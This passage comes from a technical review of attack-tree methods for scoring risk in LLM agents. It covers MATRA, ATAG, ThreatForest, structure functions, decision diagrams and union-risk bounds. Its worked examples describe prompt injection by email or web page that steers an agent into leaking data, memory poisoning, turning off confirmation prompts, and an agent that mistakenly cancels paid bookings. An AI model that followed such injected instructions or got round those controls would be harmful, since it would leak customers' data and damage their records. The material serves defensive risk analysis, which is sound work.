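The score also depends on the controls staying on. One of the nine impact scenarios is a configuration change that weakens them, and an attacker could use it as a first step towards the customer data. In its investigation of attacks on OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) describes how an attacker who had compromised the agent could turn off its requests for user confirmation and run commands directly on the host computer. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) similarly concludes from 470 security advisories that different layers of the software determine trust separately and that attackers can chain flaws across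 them.

### Harm without an attacker

The scenario in which booking records become corrupt needs no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but forgets to limit it to unpaid bookings, so it cancels every booking older than 90 days, including paid ones. Customers receive mistaken cancellation notices, the payment program tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue report is wrong.

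The tree still has two objectives, but now the first is that the model makes a mistake and the second is that the mistake takes effect. An incorrect command that the database rejects does no damage. Capability fit doesn't apply to an accident, so Van hamme and colleagues replace it with the inherent likelihood of the mistake. They rate this as Moderate, which also caps the vector's likelihood. The second objective is High because the agent can write to the database freely and doesn't ask for confirmation. The lower value is Moderate, so the risk is 2 × 3 = 6.

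A read-only database account reduces the second objective to Low and the risk to 3, but it also prevents the agent from cancelling bookings, as the developer asked. A human check before each change takes effect would preserve that function but would take up the developer's time.

The results for the three scenarios that the study works through in detail are:

| Scenario | Source | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
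|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaks | Malicious customer | None | High | Very High (9) |
| | | Sandbox | High | Very High (9) |
| | | Sandbox, email allow-list and output sanitisation | Low | Moderate (3) |
| Platform goes down | Competitor | None | High | Very High (9) |
| | | Limits on database queries | Low | Moderate (3) |
| Bookings become corrupt | Accident | None | Moderate | High (6) |
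| | | Read-only database account | Low | Moderate (3) |

In the platform scenario, a competitor plants instructions on a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The instructions make the agent run a query so large that the database stops responding to other users. A time limit on queries, a check of their estimated resource use before they run, and a cap on connections prevent this. The sandbox has no effect on either database scenario because the agent needs the database to do its job.

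The score of 6 for corrupt bookings is based on a High impact, but the study's own impact table rates accidental damage to the database's integrity as Moderate and only deliberate damage as High. With a Moderate impact, the default risk would be 2 × 2 = 4 (Moderate), and the read-only account would lower it to 2 (Low).

### What the ratings rest on

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihoods come from expert judgement. They use a three-level scale so that analysts don't claim more precision than they have, and they record the rating at every node so that others can challenge it. They suggest replacing expert judgement with results from attack tests or operating logs.

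Such results could change the scores a lot. The imagined agent runs on a Claude model, and only 2% of Zhao and colleagues' malicious emails worked with Claude Opus 4.6. If an analyst rated that Low, the steering objective would be Low and the risk would be 3 before the owner added any controls. But a customer can send many emails, so a 2% chance per email may not deserve a Low rating. The analyst can't settle this because the three levels have no probabilities attached.

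In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) take their leaf values instead from CVSS, a standard public system for rating the severity of software flaws. They draw trees for a healthcare assistant, match each step to a similar known flaw, and use the part of that flaw's score that reflects how easy it is to exploit, based on factors such as the access and privileges an attacker needs. Where no comparable flaw exists, as with some attacks on language models, they state their own assumptions. Using CVSS makes it easier to compare the leaves with other vulnerabilities an organisation tracks, but a score describes the conditions for an attack and does not measure how often the attack works.

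MATRA has so far covered only a single agent. Van hamme and colleagues expect that it may need extensions to show how an attack spreads between cooperating agents. Like any attack tree, theirs may also miss routes. But its levels make a gap easier to repair, because an analyst who learns of a new technique can see which objectives it serves and which impact scenarios need a new score.

The software has also changed since the MATRA study. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, added cloud sessions that several people can share, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. More people can write to the prompt in a shared session, so an owner who uses one would need to add those people to the tree.

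### ATAG: attack graphs from facts and rules

Analysts have to repeat this work for every agent and after every major change. Software has long done part of it for ordinary computer networks. MulVAL, an open-source tool from 2005, takes facts about a network and rules about attacks, and deduces what an attacker could achieve. A fact might be that a certain web server has a particular flaw. A rule gives the conclusion that follows if several conditions hold, and that conclusion can be a condition in another rule. MulVAL applies the rules until nothing new follows, then draws the chain of deductions as an attack graph.

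*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to systems of several agents. Its facts state which agent receives the user's input, which one produces the final output, what tools each agent has, which agents pass data to each other and which exchange data with the internet. Other facts name the model behind each agent, the model's recorded weaknesses and any missing guardrails, such as a filter for incoming text.

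They tested ATAG on a trip planner with three agents. One picks out the destination and dates from the user's request, one researches the city on the web, and one writes the itinerary. In the attack, an instruction in the request sends the research agent to a hostile website, whose content leads the last agent to direct the traveller to a place of the attacker's choice. Three rules cover this attack:

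1. An agent is open to prompt injection if it receives the user's input, its model has a recorded weakness to malicious links, and it has no input filter.
2. An agent is open to misuse of its tools if it receives data from an agent that is open to prompt injection, its model has a recorded weakness to malicious outside content, and it exchanges data with the internet.
3. An agent is open to spreading misinformation if it produces the final output, receives data from an agent that is open to tool misuse, and has a model with a recorded weakness to planted content.

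MulVAL applies the rules in order, starting from the facts about the first agent, until it derives that the itinerary agent can spread misinformation. If the owner adds an input filter to the first agent, the first rule no longer applies and the path disappears.

Real filters are less reliable than that. The EchoLeak email, for example, got past Copilot's filter. An analyst describing Copilot in ATAG's terms would not list the input filter as missing, so these rules would produce no attack path. To include this case, the analyst would need a rule for filters that sometimes fail.

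Gandhi and colleagues built a database of model weaknesses that links published attacks to specific model versions. At publication it had 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. Many records include an attack success rate, such as 64% for an attack that plants a file in the document collection of an assistant running on a small Llama 3 model.

ATAG uses these rates in two scores. An agent's score is its number of connections to other agents multiplied by the success rate, so an agent with four connections and a rate of 50% scores 2. This score can rank agents but is not a probability. To score a path, ATAG multiplies the values of all the conditions that a rule requires, and takes the highest value where several rules lead to the same goal. If the three weaknesses in the trip planner had success rates of 80%, 50% and 50% (invented figures),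 and every rule had a weight of one, the path would score 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. MATRA would take the lowest of the three values, 0.5, instead of multiplying them.

Gandhi and colleagues evaluated ATAG on the trip planner and an automated email responder, both running on GPT-4o-mini. In the attack on the responder, a first email gets one agent to reveal its instructions in a reply, and a second email uses those instructions to extract details of confidential messages from the mailbox. They carried out the attacks on both systems and report that ATAG captured every step. But they had written the rules to describe these same attacks, so the result shows that the rules work together as intended. It gives little evidence about whether ATAG would find an attack that its developers had not already carried out. They report no risk scores for either system, so the scoring remains untested.

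Under the responder's rules, which closely follow the demonstration, an agent can leak the mailbox only if it can also leak its instructions. The demonstrated attack leaked the instructions first, but an attacker who guessed well could skip the first email. ATAG would miss the leak in a system that protected its instructions but left the mailbox open.

The database can also give false reassurance. MulVAL treats a model without records as having no weaknesses, so the graph for a system built on it would be empty. The records may be missing only because nobody has added the model yet, which is likely for any recent model.

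*An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) notes that all tools of this kind can work out what an attacker could reach once they have the facts and rules, but experts have usually had to write the rules by hand. It proposes extracting the rules from written reports of past attacks. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) uses a language model to draft the first set of rules from a description in ordinary language, then examines whether the resulting graphs are valid.

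*AgentFlow* (2026) presents a tool that reads an agent's code and maps how its prompts, models, memory and tools connect. The tool then searches for places where text from a prompt can influence what the agent passes to a sensitive tool, even if the text goes through several other agents first. An analyst could use the results to check a tree for missing routes, but they do not include the chance that a model would follow an instruction that arrives by one of them.

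### ThreatForest: trees written by language models

Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, dispense with handwritten rules. Their system, developed at Amazon Web Services, takes the source code of a cloud application and produces attack trees with suggested defences. It works in stages:

1. A language model reads the code and describes the application's services, data flows and login methods.
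2. It writes about a dozen threats, each naming an attacker, an action and a consequence.
3. For each threat, it draws a tree with AND and OR gates.
4. A smaller model compares every step with the descriptions in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques against ordinary computer systems, and picks the closest match.
5. A language model proposes a defence for each technique in the tree.
6. An ordinary program assigns probabilities and compiles a report.

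Simple programs check each stage's output for missing fields or references to things that don't exist, and send the output back if they find either. A person can also correct the results at three points early in the process.

One of the test applications is a chatbot that stores its conversations in a database. For this system, ThreatForest proposed a threat in which an insider with database access steals personal information from the chat history. The insider lists the database's tables, scans the chat history, picks out personal details, and copies them to outside storage.

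The program sets each step's initial probability from its type, its depth in the tree and whether it has a matching ATT&CK technique. It then adjusts this value using the closeness of the match, the priority of the proposed defence and any notes on feasibility. It lowers the value if the step mentions technology that the application doesn't use. Finally, it combines the steps' probabilities through the gates into a "reach probability", the chance that an attacker reaches a given node.

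None of these inputs is a record of attempted attacks. The program also assigns every precondition a probability of 1, including the insider's access in the chatbot example. The reach probability for that tree is therefore the chance that an insider who already has access succeeds. To estimate the chance that the theft happens, the owner would also need the probability that such an insider exists and tries.

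Leo and colleagues ran the system on seven sample applications, including the chatbot, a travel booking service and a healthcare analytics system. It produced an average of 12 threats and about 240 attack steps per application. Three language models rated the results on 16 criteria, and a fourth could lower their scores if it found a specific defect. On a scale where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good, the trees scored 0.64, the threats 0.63 and the defences 0.68. The raters accepted 29% of the matches with ATT&CK techniques.

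The low figure for the matches matters for the probabilities, which depend on whether a match exists and how close it is. At the threshold the researchers chose, almost every step received a match, and the raters rejected most of these matches. In the chatbot example, the system paired the insider's existing access with a technique for running code.

Leo and colleagues also gave the whole task to the same language model in a single call. The raters accepted 63% of the techniques it named, more than twice the share for the full system, and also preferred its threats and defences. Its trees scored slightly lower, at 0.59, and it produced far fewer steps, 87 on average. The single call cost $1.33 and took about seven minutes, while the full system cost $7.78 and took nine. Someone could therefore run both for about $9 and compare the trees.

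The quality scores come from a panel of language models judging other language models' work. Human experts review the scores afterwards, but the published figures don't depend on their review. As a check, Leo and colleagues had a model from another family rescore a sample. Its scores were within one level of the panel's in 97.6% of judgements on the five-level criteria, but matched exactly only about half the time and tended to be higher. The panel and the other model could still overlook the same errors.

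None of the 16 criteria covers the probabilities, so the evaluation doesn't test whether attackers would succeed more often at a step with a reach probability of 60% than at one with 30%. An owner could still use the generated tree as a draft, have someone who knows the system correct it, and replace its probabilities with success rates from tests of the same steps.

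## How is a figure for the whole tree computed from its leaves?

MATRA and ATAG combine the leaf values of an attack tree by different rules, so they can give different results for the same tree. The gates only determine which combinations of steps reach the attacker's goal, so the analyst must choose what to calculate from those combinations, such as a cost or a probability.

### Which combinations reach the root

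*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) describes these combinations with a structure function. The function takes the set of leaves that the attacker has carried out and gives a node the value 1 if those leaves reach it and 0 if they don't. A leaf has the value 1 if it is in the set. An OR gate has the value 1 if at least one child does, and an AND gate only if all its children do.

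In the four-leaf tree for the email assistant, the attacker steers the agent through an incoming email (leaf 1) or a web page (leaf 2). The data leaves in an outgoing email (leaf 3) or a web request (leaf 4). The structure function at the root is:

(leaf 1 OR leaf 2) AND (leaf 3 OR leaf 4)

Four leaves can form 16 sets, and nine of them reach the root. Four of the nine are the minimal attacks, which pair one way of steering with one exit. The other five are minimal attacks with unnecessary steps added. In a tree with only OR and AND gates, adding a step never makes an attack fail, so the list of minimal attacks contains the same information as the structure function.

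### Three metrics for one tree

The following values for the leaves of this tree are invented. The success rates for leaves 3 and 4 apply once the agent is following the attacker's instructions.

| Leaf | Cost to the attacker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instructions in an email | $10 | 0.2 |
| 2. Instructions on a web page | $40 | 0.3 |
| 3. Data leaves by email | $30 | 0.5 |
| 4. Data leaves in a web request | $20 | 0.4 |

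To calculate a value for the root, the analyst chooses one operator for OR gates and one for AND gates, then works upwards.

**Cheapest attack.** An OR gate takes the lowest of its branches' costs and an AND gate takes their sum, as in Schneier's safe example. Steering costs $10 and the exit costs $20, so the cheapest attack costs $30. It uses an incoming email and a web request.

The probability of the most likely single attack comes from taking the maximum at each OR gate and the product at each AND gate. The result is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, for the attack that uses a web page and an outgoing email.

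The **probability that the root is reached when the attacker tries every leaf** is calculated from the leaves upward, assuming that they succeed or fail independently. For an OR gate, it is one minus the product of the children's probabilities of failure. For an AND gate, it is the product of their probabilities of success. Steering succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44 and the exit with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70, so the probability of reaching the root is 0.44 × 0.70 = 0.308.

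The last two results differ by about a factor of two because 0.15 is for an attacker who commits to one web page and one way out, while 0.308 is for an attacker who tries everything once. If the owner blocks web requests, the first figure stays at 0.15, because that attack doesn't use them, but the second falls to 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. The owner has to decide separately which attacker to plan for.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that the first two metrics belong to a large family. An analyst could compute any metric in this family by applying the AND operator to the leaf values of each minimal attack and then the OR operator to the results. Working up the tree gives the same answer without listing the attacks, as long as the AND operator distributes over the OR operator. Costs meet this condition because a + min(b, c) equals min(a + b, a + c).

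Another of these metrics is the least skill an attacker needs. An OR gate takes the minimum of its children's values, while an AND gate takes the maximum because the attacker must be able to carry out the hardest step. ATAG's path score uses the same operators as the metric for the most likely single attack.

The probability of reaching the root includes all nine successful sets and the chance that the remaining leaves fail, so it is not in this family. An analyst who has only a list of attack paths can easily get it wrong. The four minimal attacks have probabilities of 0.10, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.12. Adding them gives 0.45, and treating them as independent gives 0.381. Both are too high because the attacks share leaves. For example, if the web page fails to steer the agent, two of the four attacks fail together.

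### When two branches share a leaf

The same problem can occur inside a tree. Every route for injected text depends on the model following it, so an analyst who draws one branch per route will often repeat that leaf. Let a be "the model follows the injected text", with probability 0.1. Let b and c be two ways of sending the data out, each with probability 0.5. With one branch for each exit, the tree is:

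(a AND b) OR (a AND c)

Working upwards gives each branch a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the root a probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975. This is too high because it treats the model following the text as a separate, independent event in each branch, when both branches depend on the same event. If the model follows the text, at least one exit works with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the true probability for the root is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075.

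The error can also go the other way. Suppose that two agents must both approve a payment. An attacker can take over the orchestrator that instructs them both (a), or fool the first approver (b) and the second (c) separately:

(a OR b) AND (a OR c)

With the same probabilities, the attacker has a 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 chance of securing each approval, and the naive result is 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. But taking over the orchestrator, which has probability 0.1, secures both approvals at once. In the remaining 0.9 of cases, the attacker must fool both approvers, which has probability 0.25. The true result is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325.

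Branches that share a leaf tend to succeed together. A calculation that treats them as independent therefore gives too high a result at an OR gate, where the second branch is less useful as a fallback, and too low a result at an AND gate, where meeting the first requirement makes the second easier to meet. A large tree can contain both errors, and the analyst can't tell from the result which is larger.

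Working upwards from the leaves can also give the wrong cost when one leaf serves two steps. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives an example in which an intruder must pass a turnstile and then a door. A forged badge costs $100 and opens both. The intruder can also distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80. Working upwards takes the cheaper option at each step and adds the two, which gives $30 + $80 = $110. But the cheapest attack costs $100, because the intruder can use one forged badge for both steps.

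The answer of $110 would be correct if the intruder needed a new badge for the door. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg treat the two answers as different interpretations of the tree, so the analyst must decide which one fits the system. For an agent, the choice depends on whether successfully steering the model once is enough for both steps. It may be enough if both steps happen in the same session, with the injected text still in the prompt. If the second step happens in a new session and needs a second injection, the tree should have two separate leaves.

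Sometimes the analyst can avoid the problem by redrawing the tree so that the shared leaf appears only once. The first example becomes a AND (b OR c), and the second becomes a OR (b AND c). Working upwards then gives the correct 0.075 and 0.325. The email assistant's tree already has this form because steering has its own branch.

### Binary decision diagrams

Some trees can't be redrawn in this way. Suppose that three agents vote on a payment and two votes are enough. An attacker has to fool any two of them:

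(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

Every leaf appears twice, and no arrangement of OR and AND gates removes all the repetition. If a is again 0.1 and b and c are 0.5, calculating upwards from the leaves gives 0.323 for the whole tree.

A binary decision diagram gives the correct value. The analyst puts the leaves in a fixed order. Each node in the diagram stands for a leaf and has two branches, one for success and one for failure. Each branch leads to a node for the next leaf that still matters, or to an end point of 1 (the attack succeeds) or 0 (it fails). Two branches lead to the same node if the outcome depends on the remaining leaves in the same way after both. A node's value is the average of the values at the ends of its two branches, weighted by the leaf's chances of success and failure.

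For the three voters, the calculation starts from the last leaf:

1. If one of the first two votes has gone the attacker's way, c decides the result. The value here is 0.5.
2. If a succeeded, success at b completes the attack and failure leaves the decision to c. The value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
3. If a failed, success at b leaves the decision to c and failure ends the attack. The value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25.
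4. The root has the value 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30.

Each leaf counts only once on any path through the diagram. The method also works for costs. At each node, the analyst compares the cost of finishing the attack without the step to the cost of taking the step and then finishing, and keeps the lower one. For the turnstile and door, this gives $100.

The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, but the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of leaves. Its size also depends on the order of the leaves, and finding the best order is a hard problem. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that even finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared nodes is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast for every such tree.

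In practice the diagrams are often small. *ATM* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as exponential in the worst case but quite fast on real trees, and also uses it for what-if questions, such as whether any attack within a given budget avoids a certain step. An analyst can save more time by first calculating the figure for any part of the tree that connects to the rest only through its own top node, then treating that part as a single leaf.

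For one agent, the size of the tree is seldom a problem. ThreatForest's trees have about 20 steps each, so a computer can check all of the roughly one million combinations directly. Combining all 12 trees for an application would give about 240 steps, which is too many to check this way, and the analyst would need a decision diagram or a similar method.

Some metrics don't need the diagram, even when the tree has shared leaves. For example, counting a leaf twice doesn't change the least skill required, because the maximum of a number and itself is the same number. Double counting doesn't affect MATRA's ratings either, because they use only highest and lowest values.

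### Steps in a fixed order

An attacker who wants to use a hostile note in an agent's memory has to plant it before the agent can read it. The sequential AND gate represents steps like these that must happen in order. Its cost is calculated the same way as an ordinary AND gate's, because the attacker pays for both steps either way, but its time is calculated differently. If one step takes three days and another takes one, an attacker who can do both at once needs three days, while one who must do them in order needs four.

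Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues therefore add a third operator for ordered steps, so the analyst can still work upwards from the leaves if the tree has no shared nodes. They leave trees with both ordered steps and shared nodes as an open problem, because a binary decision diagram ignores the order of the attacker's steps.

Order also affects how an analyst should read a probability. Nagaraja and Bahsi divide every path for their healthcare assistant into preconditions followed by execution. In one small tree, the attacker first gains control of the channel that carries prompts, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then injects instructions. The probability for the second step should be its chance of success once the first has succeeded. A rate measured under other conditions could be very different.

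### Damage along the way

The metrics so far count only the harm at the root, but an attack that fails to reach the root can also do damage. An attacker who steers the email assistant but fails to get any data out may still have made it delete mail or save a hostile note. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, therefore give every node a damage value and add up the values of all the nodes an attack reaches.

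In one example, a cyberattack that stops production at a factory costs the attacker 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage. The attacker can instead force a door, which costs 2 units and does $10,000 of damage. Placing a bomb as well costs another 3 units, destroys a robot worth $100,000 and stops production, bringing the total damage to $310,000.

| Attacker's budget | Most damaging attack | Damage |
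|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyberattack | $200,000 |
| 3 | Cyberattack and forced door | $210,000 |
| 5 | Forced door and bomb | $310,000 |

This list is the Pareto front, which contains every attack that no other attack beats on both cost and damage. Combining all three steps is not on the list because it costs 6 units and does no more damage than the attack that costs 5.

The usual upward calculation fails here because it keeps only the best option at each node. Forcing the door looks like a poor choice by itself, since it costs more than the cyberattack and does much less damage, but it makes the bomb attack possible. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga's method also records whether each option has reached the node, so it doesn't discard such steps too early. The general problem is NP-complete. They use integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to solve it for trees with shared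 nodes where every step is certain to succeed. They leave open the case where such trees have uncertain steps.

### Accidents as leaves

Attacks on agents often depend on someone's mistake, such as an owner leaving the sandbox off. An attack-fault tree can represent this because its leaves include both attack steps, which have a cost, and accidental failures, which have a probability. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) shows that the figure for the whole tree depends on what the attacker can see before acting.

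In the paper's example, a system has two components, and disabling either one brings it down. To disable a component, the attacker must spend 10 units attacking it, and the component must also fail by accident, which happens with probability 0.5. An attacker who can't see the failures can attack one component for 10 units and succeed with probability 0.5, or attack both for 20 and succeed with probability 0.75. An attacker who can see the failures attacks one failed component, if there is one. That attacker also succeeds with probability 0.75, but spends 10 units when a component has failed and nothing otherwise, for an average of 7.5.

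A binary decision diagram can represent both accidental failures and the attacker's choices. Chance determines the next branch at some nodes, and the attacker chooses it at others. This makes the diagram a Markov decision process, a standard model for decisions under uncertainty, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's algorithm uses it to find the best strategies for each level of cost. The method assumes that the accidental failures are independent.

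The same scheme can handle an uncertain attack step if the analyst replaces it with an AND gate over two leaves: an attempt, which has a cost, and a chance event whose outcome the attacker can't know in advance. A malicious email with a 20% success rate would become one leaf for sending the email, with its cost, and another for a chance event with probability 0.2.

### Attackers who react to each result

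An attacker can also choose each step after seeing the result of the last. If the attacker has the resources to try every leaf once, this doesn't change the chance of reaching the root, but it saves effort because the attacker can stop trying to steer an agent that is already following the attacker's instructions.

With a limited budget, an attacker who reacts to the result of each attempt also has a higher chance of success. Suppose the attacker on the email assistant can make only three attempts, and the agent keeps following the instructions after one exit fails. The best fixed plan is to try both ways of steering and then an outgoing email, which succeeds with probability 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. An attacker who reacts starts with the web page. If it works, the attacker uses the two remaining attempts on the two exits. If it fails, the attacker tries steering by email and then tries the outgoing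 email. This plan succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.28.

Finding the best strategy is harder in larger trees because the steps can come in many more orders. Ten steps have more than 3.6 million possible orders. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, notes that searching for the best order can take more than exponential time, although later work found faster methods for some kinds of attacker.

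Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, solve the problem efficiently for graphs that consist of parts joined end to end or side by side. In their model, each attempt takes time, and the chance of success can fall with repeated failures until the attacker is locked out. They prove that an optimal strategy for the attacker is to give each available step a certain priority score and always try the step with the highest score. A computer can calculate these scores without listing every possible plan.

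Tan and colleagues also show how copying a step can mislead an analyst. In one example, the attacker has a route that always works and takes 2.5 units of time. A second route starts with a step that always works and takes 1 unit. This step opens 20 options, each of which takes 0.1 units and works 10% of the time. They score attacks so that quick success counts for more than slow success. The best strategy is to take the opening step and then try the options in turn, which scores 0.1769. If the analyst copies the opening step into 20 separate routes, each 10% chance seems to require 1.1 units, and the first route looks best with a score of only 0.0821. The analyst would then underestimate the attacker's best score by more than half. An injection that gives the attacker access to many of an agent's tools has the same structure.

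### Which leaf values tests can supply

Agent tests are best at measuring how often a model responds to hostile text. Some measure a single step separately from the whole attack. *WASP*, a benchmark for web agents, has two rates. According to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the intermediate rate counts every case in which the attack diverts the agent at any point, while the end-to-end rate counts only those in which the agent completes the attacker's task.

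*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight web agents on nine simulated websites. It recorded whether an agent clicked the button or link that the attacker had planted, and a program then checked whether the site had changed as the attacker wanted. These two measurements can give the values of two ordered steps. Suppose that agents clicked in 50% of runs and the attacker reached the goal in 20% (invented figures). If every success began with a click, 40% of the clicks led to success (20 ÷ 50), so the first step could be given the value 0.5 and the second 0.4.

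The value of a leaf also depends on the attacker's skill. Across the five attack types Huang and colleagues tested, the success rate was 15.2% when the attacker ignored earlier results and 20.4% when the attacker used them to improve later attempts. A tree with fixed leaf values can represent an attacker who switches between routes, but the analyst has to change a leaf's value to represent an attacker who gets better at that route.

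*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measures how often an attacker can plant a false entry in an agent's memory. In tests where the agent saved memories through a tool, the rate was about 28% for GPT-5.5 and between 8% and 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the attacker's goal. These figures combine three versions of the attack and five defences, so they don't directly apply to an agent with only one of those defences or none.

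For the attack to succeed, the planted entry must also change what the agent does. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a stored instruction made agents choose a risky tool in more than 90% of tasks. Multiplying this by the 28% success rate for planting gives about 25% for the whole attack. That figure is at most a hypothesis to test on the complete system, because the two experiments used different models and different stored text, and neither measured the chance that the second step works after the first has succeeded in the same system. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* has a rule against presenting separate component experiments as an observed attack.

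Other leaves depend on people, and an attack test can't show how likely a competitor is to attack a small booking business, how much the attacker would pay, or how often the owner forgets to turn on the sandbox. In *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024) call the lack of accurate values a key bottleneck. Statistics on attackers are hard to obtain, and old ones become less useful because the field changes quickly. Dang et al. propose using fuzzy numbers, which assign a degree of confidence to each possible value of a leaf, and calculating a fuzzy number for the root from them. Their fast method works only for trees without shared nodes.

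When some leaf values are missing, an analyst may still have information about nodes higher up. For example, a system's owner may know how often data has left the system but not by which route. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018) combines such historical data with expert knowledge to find values that are consistent across the whole tree.

A simple range for a leaf's probability is often enough. In a tree of OR and AND gates, raising the probability of a leaf can never lower the probability at the root, so the analyst only needs to calculate the root at the two ends of the range. If the chance that the email assistant sends data to an outside address is between 0.3 and 0.9 instead of 0.5, the probability at the root is between 0.26 and 0.41. If the owner knows nothing about either exit, the probability at the root is still no higher than 0.44, the chance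 that the attacker steers the agent.

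## Should per-vector results be averaged, reduced to the worst one, or combined?

A tester can summarize an agent's per-vector success rates in a single figure by averaging them, reporting only the highest, or calculating the union risk, which is the probability that at least one vector succeeds. Each figure applies to a different kind of attacker, and the choice of figure can change which of two agents looks safer.

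### Two systems with ten vectors each

Suppose a tester tries ten vectors on each of two agents, A and B. On A, one vector works 20% of the time and the other nine never work. On B, each vector works 3% of the time.

| Summary | System A | System B | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 3% | Picks one vector without regard to its success rate and tries it once |
| Maximum | 20% | 3% | Knows the best vector and tries it once |
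| Union risk, assuming independence | 20% | 26% | Tries every vector once |

System B's union risk is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. System A's union risk equals its maximum because its other nine vectors add no risk. System A therefore looks safer by the mean and the union risk, but much less safe by the maximum.

The plain mean assumes that the attacker is equally likely to choose any of the ten vectors. Attackers favour routes that are easy or familiar, so it makes more sense to weight each rate by the share of attempts the owner expects on that route. If system A's weak vector is email, and 60% of attempts arrive by email, the weighted mean is 0.6 × 20% = 12%. The owner can also use this mean to predict incidents, in this case about 120 per 1,000 attempts.

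An attacker who knows the best vector, perhaps from a published test or from trying attacks on a private copy of the agent, has a 20% chance of succeeding against system A. If a share q of attackers know the best vector and the rest choose at random, a single attempt on system A succeeds with probability 2% + 18% × q. This is higher than system B's 3% when q exceeds 1/18, or about 6%.

An attacker who combines two vectors in one attempt can exceed the highest success rate measured for any single vector. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), which tests agents that get their tools through MCP, reports that ordinary prompt injection succeeded in 20.21% of attempts on average and impersonating the user in 45.69%. Attempts that used both succeeded more often than attempts that used either alone. A tester should therefore list such a combination as a separate vector.

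The union risk is the chance of success for an attacker who tries every vector once. An attacker who tries only some of the vectors, starting with the best, needs at least eight of system B's ten to have a better chance than against system A, because seven give 19% and eight give 22%. If the attacker instead makes all ten attempts on system A's weak vector, and each has an independent 20% chance, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

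The way a tester lists the vectors can change these summaries even when the system stays the same. Adding ten vectors that never work to system A's list halves its mean to 1% but leaves its maximum and union risk unchanged. Splitting each of system B's vectors into two near-identical variants leaves its mean and maximum at 3%, but raises its union risk from 26% to 46% if the calculation treats the variants as independent.

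### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

The individual rates limit the possible values of an OR or AND gate, even if we don't assume independence. One way to see this is to imagine many attackers who each try every vector once.

Everyone who succeeds with the best vector has succeeded, so the OR gate's value is at least the largest rate. Adding up all the rates counts every successful attacker at least once, and those who succeed with several vectors more than once, so the value is at most the sum. It also can't exceed 1:

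largest rate ≤ OR ≤ sum of the rates, or 1 if the sum is larger

For system A, both limits are 20%, so its union risk is 20% regardless of how successes on different vectors are related. For system B, the limits are 3% and 30%. The lower limit applies if the same attackers succeed with every vector, and the upper limit applies if no attacker succeeds with more than one. The ten rates alone therefore don't determine which system is riskier when the attacker tries every vector.

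At an AND gate every step has to succeed, so the attack can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. The lower limit comes from applying the OR argument to failures. An attack with n steps fails if any step fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the failure rates, which is n minus the sum of the success rates. The chance of success is therefore at least 1 − (n − sum), which equals the sum minus (n − 1):

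sum of the rates − (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative ≤ AND ≤ smallest rate

If an attack needs two steps that succeed 60% and 70% of the time, the whole attack succeeds between 30% and 60% of the time, depending on how the steps are correlated. If they are independent, it succeeds 42% of the time.

When the rates are small, assuming independence gives a figure near the upper limit of the possible range at an OR gate and near the lower limit at an AND gate. System B's 26%, for example, is close to its upper limit of 30%. If an attack has to get past two filters that each miss 10% of attacks, independence gives 1%, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 10%, so an owner who relies on the 1% could be underestimating the risk by a factor of ten.

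A tester can narrow the range by measuring each step in runs where the previous step has succeeded. The invented exit rates in the email assistant's tree are defined this way. The steering vectors succeed at rates of 0.2 and 0.3, so the chance that at least one steers the agent is between 0.3 and 0.5. The exits then work at rates of 0.5 and 0.4, so the chance that at least one works is between 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying the lower limits and the upper limits gives a range of 0.15 to 0.45 for the whole attack, which includes the 0.308 calculated by assuming independence. If the tester had measured the exits separately from the steering, the range would be 0 to 0.5.

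### MATRA's rule can err in both directions

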